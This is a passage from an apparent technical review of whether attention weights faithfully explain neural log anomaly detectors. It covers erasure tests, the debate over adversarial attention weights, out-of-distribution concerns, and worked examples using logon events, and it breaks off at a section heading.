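Leave-one-out fails when inputs duplicate each other. If either of two failed logons is enough to trigger an alert, removing only one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. Jacovi and Goldberg say that tests of heatmaps generally assume each input contributes independently of the others, but they do not endorse this assumption.

A tester can avoid part of this problem by removing all the highlighted inputs together. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of datasets and measures for testing explanations of text classifiers, define two scores. Write m(x)ⱼ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class j on input x, and r for the highlighted inputs:

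comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

Suppose a classifier gives a window of 20 events a 0.95 probability of being an attack, and the display highlights two failed logons. Without those two events the probability is 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only those two it is 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both results support the explanation, since a faithful one should have high comprehensiveness and *low* sufficiency. Negative comprehensiveness would mean that removing the highlighted events raised the probability of an attack.

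The two scores can support different conclusions when events repeat. If the window had ten failed logons and the display highlighted only two, the other eight might keep the probability at 0.95 after those two were removed. Comprehensiveness would then be 0, although the highlighted pair might trigger the alert alone, in which case the explanation would be correct but incomplete.

Since attention gives every input some weight, a tester must also decide how many inputs count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. They also report the scores for randomly chosen tokens. This comparison is essential because removing half of any input is likely to change the output. In their experiments, attention tended to match human highlighting better than gradients did but scored worse on comprehensiveness.

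### Checking the direction of the effect

An explanation can identify an influential input and still mislead if it implies the wrong polarity. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, propose a check for this. They take the input x* with the largest score w(x*), ignoring the sign, and remove it:

ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*)

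Here f is the model's confidence in its original prediction. An explanation fails if w(x*), the weight of the most heavily weighted input, and ΔC, the drop in confidence when that input is removed, have opposite signs. Attention weights are always positive, so an attention explanation fails whenever removing that input makes the model more confident. Liu and colleagues report that this happened in 28% to 40% of cases on three datasets. They also found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency barely differed between explanations that passed and explanations that failed, probably because those scores pool many inputs and the error concerns only the top one.

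Whether this is a fair test of attention is debatable, because a developer could say that the weights only show which events the model attended to, not the direction of their effect. But presenting the top event on a dashboard as the reason for an alert implies that the event counted toward the alert, and *Walk the Talk* tests almost the same thing with its support rate.

The result also depends on how the tester removes the input. In the three-event example, A has the largest weight. Attention passes the test if A's term is zeroed, which lowers the score by 0.07, but fails if A is deleted, which raises the score by 0.86. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three ways of removing an input. Averaging makes the results less dependent on any one method but can hide disagreements like this.

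### Replacing the weights

A tester can also keep the input fixed and change the attention weights. Jain and Wallace did this in two ways, one of which was to shuffle the weights among the positions 100 times and record the median change in the output. If shuffling hardly changes the output, it matters little which position has which weight. In the three-event example it matters a lot, since the five other arrangements of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 change the score by 0.50 to 1.55.

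Jain and Wallace also searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights but leave the output almost unchanged (within 0.01 for text classifiers). They measured the distance between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. In the example, weights of 0, 0.494 and 0.506 again produce a score of 0.47, at a divergence of 0.35. An analyst would blame A after seeing the original weights but ignore it after seeing the new ones. Jain and Wallace concluded that one cannot say a model made a prediction *because* it attended in a particular way if very different weights would have given the same prediction.

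Such weights are to be expected in the example. Three weights that sum to 1 leave two numbers free, and keeping the score at 0.47 fixes only one of them. With 50 events, 49 numbers would be free before the score is fixed. It matters more whether the model could have produced the alternative weights. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objects that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for a separate set for each input, so no trained attention layer had to produce them. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the layer might be unlikely to produce these weights, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations.

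### When the altered input is itself strange

The chief objection to erasure is that it creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Deleting the authentication type from a logon line, for example, gives a detector trained on ten-token lines a line with nine. If the score jumps, the cause could be the missing information or the broken format. Anomaly detectors are especially prone to this problem because they are designed to give unusual inputs high scores. Deleting a harmless logon can leave a logoff with no logon before it, which is itself suspicious.

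Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual form of this objection is too weak. They point out that, for one trained model, the output undoubtedly changed because the tester replaced some inputs. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

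Their own objection is that a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on accidents of training, such as its random starting point. They imagine a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words, whose predictions are explained by replacing the word with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. To use invented figures, suppose the model gives "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The word's importance is 0.85 if the model happens to give the mask 0.10, but only 0.05 if it happens to give the mask 0.90. The model has learned the same thing about "excellent" in both cases. The importance score therefore depends mostly on chance, although people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

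One method, which Hase and colleagues describe, is ROAR. It removes the supposedly important inputs from the data and retrains the model, so that the model is tested on the kind of incomplete data it was trained on. But ROAR can only evaluate large sets of explanations together, so an analyst can't use it to check whether the explanation of one alert is right. It also measures the behaviour of the retrained model rather than the original, which is the one the organisation uses.

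Another reply is to fill the gap with typical data. A language model proposes likely tokens, and the tester averages the predictions over them, weighted by how likely each is. Hase and colleagues compared this with four other ways of removing tokens, including deletion and a mask symbol. They removed the same random tokens each time and measured accuracy, on the reasoning that a model should remain more accurate on inputs that are less strange to it. Averaging over likely tokens was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. That is a surprising result, but accuracy is an imperfect measure here. A realistic replacement word can carry meaning of its own and change the correct answer. (With anomalies there is the further choice of what counts as a normal replacement.)

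Hase and colleagues prefer to train on the altered inputs from the start. For each training example, they add a copy that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random, with the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. In a test on one of them, it raised accuracy on inputs with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods.

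This kind of training also made many explanations score worse. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the best comprehensiveness score found by random search fell from 55.8 points to 31.6. Hase and colleagues suggest that strange inputs can more easily push an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme, which may account for part of a high score. However, developers have to plan for this training before they deploy a detector. Masked detectors such as LogBert already train on partly hidden sequences, although a test that hides most of a sequence could still hide more than their training did.

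### Removing equal amounts

Even with familiar inputs, a comparison between two explanations can be unfair if the tester keeps more of the input for one than for the other. Huang and Chan found this problem in a test that uses each token's attribution score as the probability of keeping it. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while attention scores kept 17. Random scores got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.052 (higher is better on this version of the measure), because they left the model more to read. The result therefore doesn't show that attention is worse than chance.

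Huang and Chan correct for differences in scale by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the input. Suppose one method gives four events scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09. The first keeps 60% of the events on average and the second 41%. Squaring the first method's scores gives exactly the second's, so the methods differ only in scale, and the correction gives them the same result. With this correction, attention beat random scores on the film reviews for both of the main language models that Huang and Chan tested.

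They acknowledge that the correction does not make the altered inputs natural, because the test still blanks out tokens. They also found that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the input. They could not tell whether the methods had ranked the top tokens badly or the models needed more context.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, turn these concerns into a definition. They define faithfulness relative to a set of interventions, such as hiding tokens, and a tolerance ξ. It has two conditions. *Agreement* requires the attribution to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

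|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

*Validity* requires that the model's training covered the altered inputs, which is the condition that ordinary erasure often violates.

In the three-event example, attention weights alone cannot satisfy agreement, because a weight of 0.7 does not predict any particular change in the score. Multiplying each weight by its projection gives a prediction. For zeroing, the prediction is exact, so ξ can be 0 and the explanation is perfectly faithful. For deletion, it is off by 0.03 for B, 0.07 for C and 0.93 for A. The error for A is about twice the entire score, so the explanation is badly wrong about deletion.

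To satisfy validity, Madsen and colleagues trained their own language model to restore hidden tokens, so that its training included inputs with hidden tokens. Their attribution for each token is the measured effect of hiding it, so attributions and measured effects automatically agree when one token is hidden at a time. Predicting the effect of hiding several tokens is harder. Adding up the individual effects would fail for the two duplicate failed logons, because each appears to have no effect when hidden alone.

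A tolerance also allows for degrees of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg called for in 2020. They observed that a single counterexample can show that a method is not always faithful, but proving that it is would require checking an enormous number of inputs. They expected every method to fail this strict standard, and proposed measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. A detector's developer could do this by reporting the prediction error separately for each type of alert, since weights that work well for failed logons may not work for file transfers.

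## Did experiments on recurrent classifiers show that attention is not explanation?

In 2019, several groups of researchers tested whether attention weights explain the decisions of recurrent networks that classify text. They showed that the weights are an unreliable guide to what the network relied on, especially when a recurrent layer has mixed the inputs first. They did not show that the weights are arbitrary, and on one medical task that resembles anomaly detection the weights performed fairly well. Language research has since largely replaced recurrent networks with transformers, but the results still matter for detectors such as LogRobust and CANGuard, which apply attention to the states of a recurrent network, as the tested classifiers did.

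### Weak agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text forwards and backwards, with one attention layer on top. Most of their tasks had two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. Two tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC, a database of hospital records. The network had to recognise whether a summary carried the diagnosis code for diabetes in one, and whether anaemia was chronic or acute in the other. They also tested question answering and natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

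For comparison, they trained a simpler network without a recurrent layer, in which each hidden state depends on only one word. They then ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with those by gradient and by leave-one-out. The table gives the average Kendall's τ for five tasks, with the two classes separated by a slash.

| Task | Average length in words | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | No recurrence, gradient |
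|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (negative / positive) | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (negative / positive) | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts (baseball / hockey) | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes (no / yes) | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anaemia (acute / chronic) | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

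A τ of 0.40 means that two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. τ was generally higher between gradients and leave-one-out scores than between attention and either of them, by more than 0.2 on average. Irrelevant words should add noise to all of these comparisons, so noise alone cannot explain why attention did worse.

In the simpler network, attention and gradients agreed closely partly because of how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, and without a recurrent layer the gradient for a word is then roughly proportional to its weight. But leave-one-out doesn't have this problem, and its agreement with attention was also higher without recurrence, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent layer lowered agreement because it lets every word influence every hidden state.

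Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a review that calls a film a waste of time. The network classified the review as negative with near certainty (an output of 0.01, where 1 is positive) and gave "waste" a high weight. They then found different weights that emphasised "was" and also produced 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading. For many texts in other tasks, they also found weights that hardly changed the output, even though they were almost as different from the originals as the measure allows.

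The diabetes task was an exception. When the network classified a patient as having diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only weights fairly similar to the originals. For patients classified as not having diabetes, very different weights gave the same output. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words are almost enough for a positive diagnosis, and that the prediction fails if the network does not attend to them.

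Kendall's τ does not show this. In the table, the positive diabetes records have a lower τ than the negative ones (0.38 against 0.47 for gradients). An average record has 1,858 words, so τ depends mostly on how the two rankings order words that don't affect the prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that attention might agree well with the other measures on the top few words only. A low τ over a long window of log events is therefore weak evidence that attention picks the wrong few events for a dashboard to highlight.

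### Removing hidden states until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently used a more lenient test. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states that the attention layer takes as input, so attention could not fail because of anything the recurrent layer had already done to the words.

Serrano and Smith's networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of film, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten possible answers in each case. Some applied attention to all the words of a text. Others were hierarchical, first combining words into sentences and then applying attention to the sentences. To remove a hidden state, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1.

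Serrano and Smith first removed only the state with the highest weight. This usually changed the output more than removing a random state did, and when it didn't, the two weights were often nearly equal. These results made the weights look informative, but the effects were small. In 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, neither removal changed the decision of hierarchical networks with a recurrent layer, even though these networks typically weigh ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith thought repeated evidence explained part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

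They then removed states in ranked order, starting from the top, until the network changed its decision. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order, ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and ranking by the product of weight and gradient.

The three-event example from the previous section shows how the rankings can differ. Events A, B and C have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and projections of 0.1, 3.0 and −2.0, for a score of 0.47. Suppose any score above 0 raises an alert. A tester who follows the attention weights removes A first, which raises the score to 1.33. Removing B next leaves only C and a score of −2.0, so the alert disappears after two removals. In this example, the gradient with respect to an event's weight is that event's projection, so a tester who follows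 the gradients removes B first. The score falls to −0.16 and the alert disappears after one removal.

Serrano and Smith found the same pattern in their networks, 16 of which had a recurrent or convolutional layer before the attention layer. In all 16, the gradient order flipped the decision sooner than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In ten of them, the gradient order was faster on more than half of all texts. The attention order often did better than a random order, but clearly worse than the alternatives.

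In an appendix, Serrano and Smith report a different comparison, which suits a dashboard that shows only one event. They counted how often removing the single top-ranked state flipped the decision. Ranking by the gradient alone led to fewer flips than ranking by attention in 14 of 24 networks, while ranking by the product of weight and gradient led to more flips than attention in all 24. An attention weight therefore contains useful information about influence, but a developer who also has the gradient can pick a better top event by multiplying the two.

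When attention covered the words of a text after a recurrent layer, flipping the classifier's decision also often required removing a large share of several hundred words, whichever ranking set the order of removal. An explanation that long is unusable, even if it is correct. In networks with neither a recurrent nor a convolutional layer, decisions flipped after far fewer removals, and attention ranked the states about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

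### Weights belong to the model that learned them

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation experiments convincing, but rejected the conclusions from the replaced weights. They objected that those weights did not have to come from a trained attention layer. They also thought the search for them was too easy, since the tester can adjust 179 weights for an average film review, while a two-way classifier outputs only one number.

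Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the two-way classification tasks. They first trained the same LSTM with every attention weight fixed at an equal value. This barely lowered F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the two news tasks, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". F1 fell most on the Diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706.

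Next they trained the network from eight different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights varied little on film-review sentences, but on records without a diabetes diagnosis they varied so much that the very different weights Jain and Wallace had found there seem less remarkable. A developer who retrains a detector might likewise find that it highlights different events in the same window with no anomaly.

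The third test used frozen attention weights from the trained LSTM to guide a network that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. The last four columns of the table give its F1 scores with different weights.

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Word-by-word, equal weights | Word-by-word, its own weights | Word-by-word, LSTM's weights | Word-by-word, adversary's weights |
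|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the word-by-word network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the LSTM's weights, it also outperformed the LSTM with equal weights. This is good evidence that the weights identify useful words, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because the LSTM computed them after reading the whole text and may have passed information about the context through them. Weights can also help a second network without correctly describing how the first one reached its decisions.

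For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete LSTM with its own attention layer that has to work on every text. Its training minimised this quantity:

loss = (difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights)

The first term rewards the adversary for matching the original network's predictions, and the second rewards it for using different attention weights. Raising λ gives the second term more influence. With λ at 0, the adversary was trained only to match the predictions, and its attention weights stayed close to the original ones, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.04 to 0.10 (the maximum is about 0.69).

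With a larger λ, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries for all four tasks that matched the original network's F1, with attention weights that diverged from the original's by more than 0.4. On full film reviews, one adversary reached a divergence of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905. The weights were harder to manipulate on the Diabetes task. F1 was still 0.775 at a divergence of 0.409, but fell to 0.690 at 0.646. Jain and Wallace's basic finding therefore still held, though Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that the original search had made the weights seem considerably easier to change than they are.

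They also gave the word-by-word network the weights of an adversary trained with a fairly large λ. The network did badly on three tasks (last column of the table), and on two of them it did worse than with equal weights. On anaemia it did as well as with the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to the adversary's weights staying closer to the originals, because the task's labels are skewed and its positive records contain few words that indicate the label.

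They conceded that very different weights can produce the same predictions, even when a single trained model has to compute all the weights. Researchers who want the single faithful account of a decision should therefore be cautious about attention. They maintained that trained attention still captures something meaningful about how words relate to predictions, and that these results do not invalidate work that uses attention only to give plausible explanations.

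Neither kind of adversary directly tests whether the original weights are faithful. Jain and Wallace kept the original network but inserted weights that its attention layer may never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a different network with a working attention layer, and that network may have reached the same predictions in a different way. Two detectors can raise the same alert for different reasons, in which case a correct explanation of one would be wrong for the other. Serrano and Smith's removals are more informative about faithfulness because they measure how much the original network depended on each state.

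### One text or two

The classifiers in these experiments read one text at a time, and Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that this explains the poor results. With a single text, the attention layer gives each position the score

sᵢ = c · tanh(W hᵢ + b)

where W, b and c are the same for every text, so the score depends only on the hidden state at that position. Vashishth and colleagues compare the layer to a *gate*, a component that turns each input up or down according to the input itself. When there are two texts, such as a question and a passage, the score for a word in the passage also depends on the question. They claimed that attention explains decisions in the second case but not in the first.

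They tested this by replacing the learned weights with equal ones, either throughout training and use or only after training.

| Task | Measure | Learned weights | Equal weights from the start | Equal weights only after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Accuracy | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| Yelp ratings | Accuracy | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Inference between two sentences | Accuracy | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
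| Questions about a short story | Accuracy | 96.1 | 51.7 | 32.7 |
| English–German translation | BLEU | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

The design of the networks accounts for much of the large difference between tasks with one text and tasks with two. In the inference task, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence can affect the answer only through the attention weights. With equal weights, the network cannot use the second sentence, and its accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three answers would give. This shows that the weights carry information the network needs, but not that the word with the highest weight is the reason for the answer.

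Calling the layer a gate doesn't settle the matter for single texts either, since a gate that nearly shuts out a hidden state does limit that state's influence. The last column makes this clearer. A network trained with equal weights from the start classified film reviews almost as well as the original, but imposing equal weights on the original network after training cost 6.3 points. The task did not require attention, yet the trained network had come to depend on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's rule that unneeded attention cannot explain anything overlooks this possibility. (Networks trained with equal weights have also adapted to them, as Vashishth and colleagues note, while the original network had never encountered them.)

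Vashishth and colleagues also asked people to judge whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. They used 100 texts with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights for each of two tasks. On film reviews, annotators found the original weights meaningful in 84% of cases. They found most of the shuffled weights meaningless, but shuffling lowered the network's accuracy only from 91% to 84%. On questions about short stories, shuffling lowered accuracy from 98% to 24%. The original weights for film reviews therefore convinced people even though the network could usually predict correctly without them.

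### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked what the weights were supposed to be for. Most papers in the dispute wanted to find which inputs mattered most to a prediction, usually for a model's developer. Attribution methods are designed for this and typically follow the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients, since a developer could use the gradients themselves if they are good enough to serve as the standard.

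The usual practical defence of attention is that the model already computes the weights for every prediction, so they need no extra computation. Bastings and Filippova answer that computing a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass through the network. That is little computation for a single alert, but a detector that scores hundreds of millions of events would presumably compute gradients only for the events it flags.

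They acknowledged that attribution methods have limits. Some give unintuitive results, removing inputs can create strange data, and a list of scores shows little about how inputs combine. They also accepted that attention might suit other users and goals, and cited an experiment by Strout and colleagues in which attention trained on human labels helped people finish a task faster. A SOC analyst is not a developer, but the argument still applies to the analyst's main question of what the score depended on.

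Grimsley and colleagues, whose argument Bastings and Filippova summarise, agreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter that nobody can change the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network the same. But they drew the opposite conclusion, that attention therefore cannot be a causal explanation at all. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that displayed weights can mislead people about what a model relies on. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) concluded from studies of human trust and reliance that attention fails as an explanation, even on tasks where the weights correlate well with other measures of importance.

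Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research that followed the first two papers in *Is Attention Explanation?* Several later experiments supported Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agrees poorly with other measures. Results were more favourable on tasks related to grammar, where researchers used attention to describe what a model does in general. An analyst needs a different kind of explanation, because knowing that part of a model usually attends to the objects of verbs (or to source computers) doesn't explain why the model flagged a particular logon. Bibal and colleagues also noticed that researchers in different areas seldom cited each other. Their table of reviewed works lists no anomaly detection task.

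The disagreement is unresolved. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, considered it unlikely to end soon, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Much of it persists because people mean different things by "explanation". On the narrower question of whether raw weights reliably rank influence in recurrent classifiers, most of the evidence suggests they do not. Liu and colleagues later included LSTM classifiers in their polarity test, and raw attention was among the worst of the nine methods they compared. Multiplying the weights by gradients improved the results considerably, as it had for Serrano and Smith.

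### Which results apply to anomaly detectors?

The finding about recurrent layers applies most directly to anomaly detectors. Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, both found that attention did much better as an explanation when each hidden state described a single word. An LSTM or GRU mixes log events as it mixes words, so a detector that applies attention afterwards has the same weakness. *DeepEAD* might do better because its weights multiply the vectors of single attributes, although it computes those weights from a summary of all the events.

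The labels differ more from those in anomaly detection. The film reviews and news articles were split roughly equally between classes, and a negative review contains its own evidence, such as the word "waste", whereas a window of log events is usually normal because it contains nothing suspicious. The diabetes task is a better model of detection because only 319 of its 1,614 test records were positive. Those positive records gave some of the strongest results in favour of attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter called it a detection-type dataset and confirmed that different weights were hardest to find for its positive cases. The weights of a classifier that recognises attacks by one or two distinctive events may therefore be more trustworthy than the film-review results suggest.

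This comparison has limits. One record in five is still a far higher rate than the one event in 2.4 million in the Los Alamos test data, and the favourable result comes from a single hospital dataset. If Jain and Wallace's conjecture is right, that result also depends on a few words that nearly give away the diagnosis. The U66 logon had no such token, because every field in it was ordinary by itself. Repetitive attacks, such as hundreds of failed logons, also differ from the diabetes case, because no single event is likely to be decisive. The direct evidence from *Walk the Talk* is also discouraging, since deleting the top event often failed to have the expected effect in detectors that do learn from labels.

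Attention weights are even less trustworthy when a detector does not raise an alert. On negative diabetes records, the weights changed with the random starting point and could change drastically without affecting the output. An analyst reviewing a missed attack should not take the highlighted events as the reason the detector raised no alert.

These experiments hardly cover forecasting detectors, which choose among thousands of possible tokens rather than two or ten classes. Serrano and Smith warned that with so many outputs, almost any removal might change the top prediction, which makes a changed decision too crude a measure. For a detector like the one by Brown and colleagues, a tester could instead measure how much the surprisal of the observed token changes. The text classifier results give no basis for predicting how well attention would do on that test.

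Developers can easily reuse the equal-weights test. Brown and colleagues had in effect already run one version of it, because their tiered model without attention used a plain average of the hidden states and detected attacks almost as well. That suggests the task hardly needs attention, but the film-review results show that a trained network can depend on attention weights even when its task does not require them. To find out whether a deployed detector depends on its attention weights, a developer should make them equal without retraining the detector and measure how much the scores of its actual alerts change.

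## Why can a heavily weighted input have little influence?

A developer can find out that a detector hardly depends on its attention weights by making them equal, but this test doesn't explain why. Each weight multiplies one term of a sum inside a larger network. Other factors in the calculation can spread the weight's effect over several inputs, cancel it or reverse it, and the equations show when this can happen.

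### The weight belongs to a position

When a detector applies attention to an LSTM's hidden states, the weight αᵢ multiplies hᵢ, and hᵢ depends on every token up to position i. Suppose that one token, xⱼ, changes slightly while the weights stay fixed. The change reaches the attention output through every state from j onwards:

change in output = Σᵢ αᵢ × (change in hᵢ), with i running from j to the last state

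The weight αⱼ appears in only one of these terms, so a token whose own state has a tiny weight can still have a large effect through later states.

The U66 line shows how much this could matter. The table gives the weights that Brown and colleagues reported for predicting the destination computer. The last column is an illustration based on the assumption that each hidden state is half the previous state and half the new token.

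| Token just read | Weight on the hidden state | Token's share of the weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| U66 (source user) | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| DOM1 (source domain) | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| U66 (destination user) | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| DOM1 (destination domain) | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The largest weight is about 12 times the smallest, but the largest share is less than twice the smallest. The two U66 tokens have a combined weight of 0.21 but supply 0.35 of the average. A real LSTM has gates that vary with the input, so the true shares could be more or less even than these, and the weights are not enough to determine which.

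Mixing can also make the hidden states resemble each other. If they were all the same vector h, the weighted average would be h whatever the weights were. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured this similarity in LSTMs using *conicity*, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states, which equals 1 when all the states point the same way. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their text and clinical datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. They think this similarity is one likely reason shuffling the weights often changes so little.

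Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, looked at the same problem from the output side. If a classifier's last layer is linear, its output before conversion to a probability is

output = Σᵢ αᵢ (w · hᵢ + b)

where w and b are the same for every position. Each hidden state therefore has an output of its own, the one the classifier would give if that state had all the weight. If the states in a window of log events have outputs of 2.8, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, every possible set of weights gives a result between 2.8 and 3.2. The classifier would flag the window whichever event it weighted most.

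Tutek and Šnajder converted these separate outputs into probabilities. On a task of sorting news articles into world and business, the average probability for a single position was 0.887, so most positions alone would have produced a fairly confident answer. On full film reviews the average was 0.625, which suggests the problem depends a good deal on the task.

Transformers also mix information across tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how sensitive each hidden state in BERT, a 12-layer language model, is to each input token. The token at a state's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. Even so, a simple linear transformation followed by a search for the nearest match recovered 93% of the tokens from the last layer. A state can therefore be recognisable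 as "the state at C17693" even though most of what affects it comes from other tokens.

### A route around attention

A weight also says little if the prediction gets most of its information by another route. In the detector by Brown and colleagues, the last layer reads the newest hidden state hₜ₋₁ alongside the attention output a. Splitting the last layer's matrix into the part that multiplies each of them gives

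scores for the next token = hₜ₋₁ Wₕ + a Wₐ + b

As an invented example, suppose that C1966 scores 4.0 below "Kerberos", the network's mistaken best guess, and that hₜ₋₁ accounts for 3.8 of the difference and the attention output a for 0.2. Removing the attention output would then narrow the gap by only 0.2, so the weights on the older states would help explain only a twentieth of it. Brown and colleagues do not report how large the two parts were.

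In the Semantic 1 version, the newest state also produces the query. C17693, the last token read before this prediction, can therefore affect which older states get weight without receiving any itself. Classifiers such as CANGuard lack this direct route, but an event can still affect the states at other positions through the recurrent layer.

### A large weight on a small or irrelevant value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output of a transformer's attention head as

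output = Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ)

where f turns the hidden state xᵢ into a value and applies the head's output matrix. An input's contribution is the product αᵢ f(xᵢ), so they propose measuring the length of that vector, ‖αᵢ f(xᵢ)‖, rather than αᵢ alone. If a comma has a weight of 0.60 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, its contribution has length 0.06. A failed logon with a weight of 0.10 and a vector of length 3 contributes five times as much, 0.30.

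In a test of BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages, the marker that separates two texts received very large weights, as earlier researchers had noticed, but its contributions were small. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the marker's weights and the lengths of its transformed vectors was −0.69, so larger weights tended to be offset by shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for ordinary words. Weights alone are therefore most misleading for tokens with little content.

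BERT also gave rarer words longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector's length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. If a log model learned the same pattern, a token as common as DOM1 might contribute little despite a weight of 0.49. This is only a possibility, because Brown and colleagues' network is an LSTM and they did not report the size of its values.

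An event with a large attention weight and a long value vector can still have little influence, because the rest of the network may not use the direction in which the vector points. Suppose a linear output layer uses only the first component of each value. An event with the value (0, 5) then adds nothing to the anomaly score at any weight, because its projection onto the direction the layer uses is 0. In this network, an event's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by its projection. If more layers follow attention, no single projection gives the contribution, and a developer needs an approximation such as a gradient.

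### Direction

The projection can also be negative. Suppose the score is a surprisal and two context events each have a weight of 0.40. One is a failed logon from C17693, with a projection of 2.0, and the other is a successful logon by U66 from the same computer the day before, with a projection of −1.5. The first raises the score by 0.80 and the second lowers it by 0.60. A heatmap of the weights colours them identically, although the second event is a reason to close the alert.

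Softmax produces only positive numbers, so an attention weight can't show whether an input raised or lowered the anomaly score. Gradient-based explanations can have the same limitation, because developers often reduce a gradient to its length, which is never negative. To show the direction, they have to keep the sign, for example by multiplying the gradient by the input vector.

### Weight has to go somewhere

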